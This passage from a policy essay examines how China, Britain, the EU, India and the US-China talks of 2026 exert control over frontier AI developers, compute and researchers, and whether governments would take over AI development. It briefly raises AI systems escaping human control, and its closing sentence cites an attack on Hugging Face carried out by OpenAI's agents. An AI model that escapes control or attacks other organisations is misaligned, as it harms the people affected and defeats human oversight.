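The state has more control over computing power. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises state-owned companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for national monitoring and allocation. Officials could use the data centres to favour one laboratory or deny computing power to another.

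### Control over staff and sales

In 2026 China extended its travel restrictions to leading AI specialists at private companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that those at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need permission to go abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but seldom by private employees. Officials choose whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country, so a junior researcher could be restricted when a senior manager is not.

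Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that by the end of the month some executives' spouses and children needed permission even for short trips. Reports of these travel permits rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so the number of people who need one is not publicly known.

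These curbs would make a takeover easier because Chinese researchers would struggle to take their knowledge abroad, whereas a coerced American laboratory might quickly lose its best researchers. Chinese researchers could still resign or work slowly, and the Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may now leave China earlier in their careers.

Chinese officials have also used their power over sales of companies to foreign buyers. Manus, an AI agent start-up founded in China, had moved its headquarters and most of its operations to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the two companies to undo the sale (Liu, 2026, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). By then, Meta had already built Manus into its own systems. China claimed authority over the sale because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had developed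 the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

Chinese officials had gained some leverage before the order. In March they had restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning to others, because a completed deal is hard to reverse. But the order worked, and in August Manus cancelled the sale and went back to operating on its own, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

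The state restricted who could own Manus but did not take over the company. Beijing has also reportedly begun requiring approval for American investment in Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, another model developer. Chinese officials can therefore block a release or a sale more easily than American officials, but there is little public evidence that they decide what a laboratory trains next. By the standard used for Washington's actions, this is extensive soft nationalisation, but it falls short of the predicted takeover.

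### Does China have a superintelligence project?

China has no publicly known central project to build superintelligence. The state funds institutes that study general AI, but private companies build most of the country's leading models. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those companies are deeply involved in military industry. It describes the main national programme, AI Plus, as an effort to spread AI through factories, services and government offices.

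A secret project is possible, but it would need a large share of China's advanced chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, claims that China is probably many years behind in making them, though he has an interest in presenting American export controls as a success. If chips are even moderately scarce, the project would leave private laboratories short, and foreign analysts would probably notice when those laboratories' models stopped improving.

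The Cairo Review suggests several things that might push Beijing further:

- a laboratory becomes indispensable but resists official guidance;
- a model causes a serious accident or political unrest;
- a crisis breaks out over Taiwan, or with the United States;
- an American laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold first;
- Chinese companies move their computing power beyond the state's reach.

Even then, the analyst expects tighter licensing and direct instructions to come before any expropriation. Only the accident involves a danger from AI itself, and the others are about rivalry or obedience. This is one person's reading of mostly public documents, and China's leaders may see the matter differently in private.

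Chinese leaders speak publicly of human control more readily than Donald Trump does. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A Chinese government-backed framework for AI safety, revised in 2025, also warns that AI could escape human control, and some Chinese military scholars list superintelligence among the long-term risks. But Chinese officials use "controllable" to mean many things, including freedom from foreign suppliers, so Xi's remark is weak evidence that he fears extinction.

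China's record weakens one explanation for why governments have left frontier AI in private hands, that law and politics prevent them from taking it. The Chinese government could probably seize a laboratory at short notice, but it seems to have decided that private companies make faster progress. That is a good reason to leave them alone if the aim is to catch up with the United States. It would not persuade a leader who thought faster progress might kill everyone.

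### Britain and the European Union

European leaders talked about extinction earlier and more directly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted a warning by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Six weeks later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through superintelligence, but he called this very unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it. Neither leader proposed taking over an AI developer.

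Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, because the government first needed to understand the technology. He brought governments, including China's, to a summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, which hires researchers to test models for dangerous abilities. Companies allow this testing voluntarily. The institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop anyone from releasing it.

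In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more attention to crime and national security. Britain had built up expertise that most governments lack, which should help its officials recognise a real danger in time, but it had given them few means of responding to one.

The European Union gave itself legal powers over developers instead. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's order. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

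The Commission's enforcement powers under the Act began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers go further than anything the US government had in place in late 2026, but they depend on companies wanting to sell in Europe. The Commission can't stop a training run in Texas, and an American laboratory could keep its most advanced system for internal use. If that system escaped human control, it would endanger Europeans even though it had never been offered in Europe.

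### India's stake in a national developer

India's reported stake in Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, is closer to ownership than anything Britain or the EU has done. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a large language model in India and gave it access to thousands of subsidised chips. Sarvam focuses on Indian languages, which foreign developers have often served badly.

Indian officials want the country to be able to build AI without depending on American or Chinese companies, and the stake in Sarvam gives the public some return on the chips. The desire for national capacity is a reason to speed up AI development, so the stake is comparable to the US government's holding in Intel, not a response to existential risk. Sarvam is also some way behind the frontier, so controlling it would give India very little say over superintelligence.

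### Why most governments have nothing to take over

Most countries have no frontier developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He finds the AI chip supply chain more concentrated than that for nuclear material. Each export-controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

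Starting from nothing would be extremely expensive. Belfield calculates that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. The data centre would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

Britain's economy produces roughly $4 trillion a year. If it spent 0.4 per cent of that on AI, the same share the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend about $16 billion a year. The largest cloud companies together expected to spend nearly twenty times that on infrastructure in 2025.

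A British government would gain little by nationalising Google DeepMind's London business, because the parent company and most of the chips would still be abroad.

A few governments could do more to stop frontier AI than to build it. The Netherlands could withhold its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could withhold its chips. Either government could slow every frontier laboratory within a few years without owning any of them. However, existing chips would keep working, and both governments depend on American protection.

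### A partnership of allies

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a way for countries without a frontier laboratory to gain some control over development. The United States and its allies would conduct frontier training runs with private companies in an "Allied Public-Private Partnership". He combines this with three other institutions that would keep dangerous projects from continuing outside the partnership.

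Each country would first regulate large training runs at home. Companies would tell the government about planned runs, and might later have to show that a run was acceptably safe before starting it. Auditors could send coded queries to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that took too long to respond might be busy with an undeclared training run.

An international agency would then check that countries enforced common standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the standards could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join and companies a strong reason to obey, since nobody can train a frontier model without chips.

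The partnership itself would grow in five steps:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project.
2. They run it with companies.
3. They increase investment gradually, depending on the results.
4. They bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.
5. They seek agreements with adversaries.

Training would take place at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, a standard that would probably stop criminal gangs but not the most capable states. He thinks a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single country, and less likely to provoke rivals.

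By the fourth step, the partnership would direct frontier development as a whole, so it would fulfil the prediction if governments set its aims. Unlike in Leopold Aschenbrenner's project, allies would have a formal share. They have reason to want one, because when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, British and Indian customers lost access along with everyone else, and their governments had no say.

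Washington has less reason to agree. It already has the companies and most of the computing power, so it would be giving allies influence in return for money and help controlling the chip supply. A president who expected superintelligence within months wouldn't wait for a pilot project, and Belfield accepts that the institutions could take years or decades to build. He also assumes that better AI will keep requiring far more chips. If that changed, excluding a country from the chip trade would no longer stop it from building better AI.

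Belfield and Aschenbrenner both put agreements with adversaries last in their plans. China would face a well-funded American alliance for years before anyone offered it an agreement, and might start its own project in response. The United States and China could instead start talking before either had a national project, as they did in 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

| Date | Place | Result |
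|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | First official talks on AI |
| November 2024 | Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | The two governments agree to hold a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | A promise of closer cooperation, and an unwritten understanding on military AI |

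Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the US changed presidents. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to new talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz reports that Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, while China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. Two governments can both want to keep dangerous models from such groups and still compete to build them.

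In September the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence" (China's version of the agreement says "AI") and agreed on a direct channel for incidents. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

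Neither government accepted any limit on development. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At least for now, that position rules out a verified ban, the measure that a government frightened of superintelligence would have most reason to want.

Bessent was slightly more ambitious before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared tests could matter a lot later, because a treaty on dangerous models would need both countries to agree on which models are dangerous.

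The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump told the wider meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

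Bessent said after the talks that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying this had nothing to do with competition. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The agreement would restrict how armies use AI, but a company or state could comply fully while training a superintelligent system.

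The incident channel may affect leaders' beliefs more than their actions. If an AI system escaped a Chinese laboratory, an early call to Washington might convince American officials of a danger they had dismissed when their own companies described it. But each government can report only what it knows and is willing to admit. The White House could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, until OpenAI noticed it.
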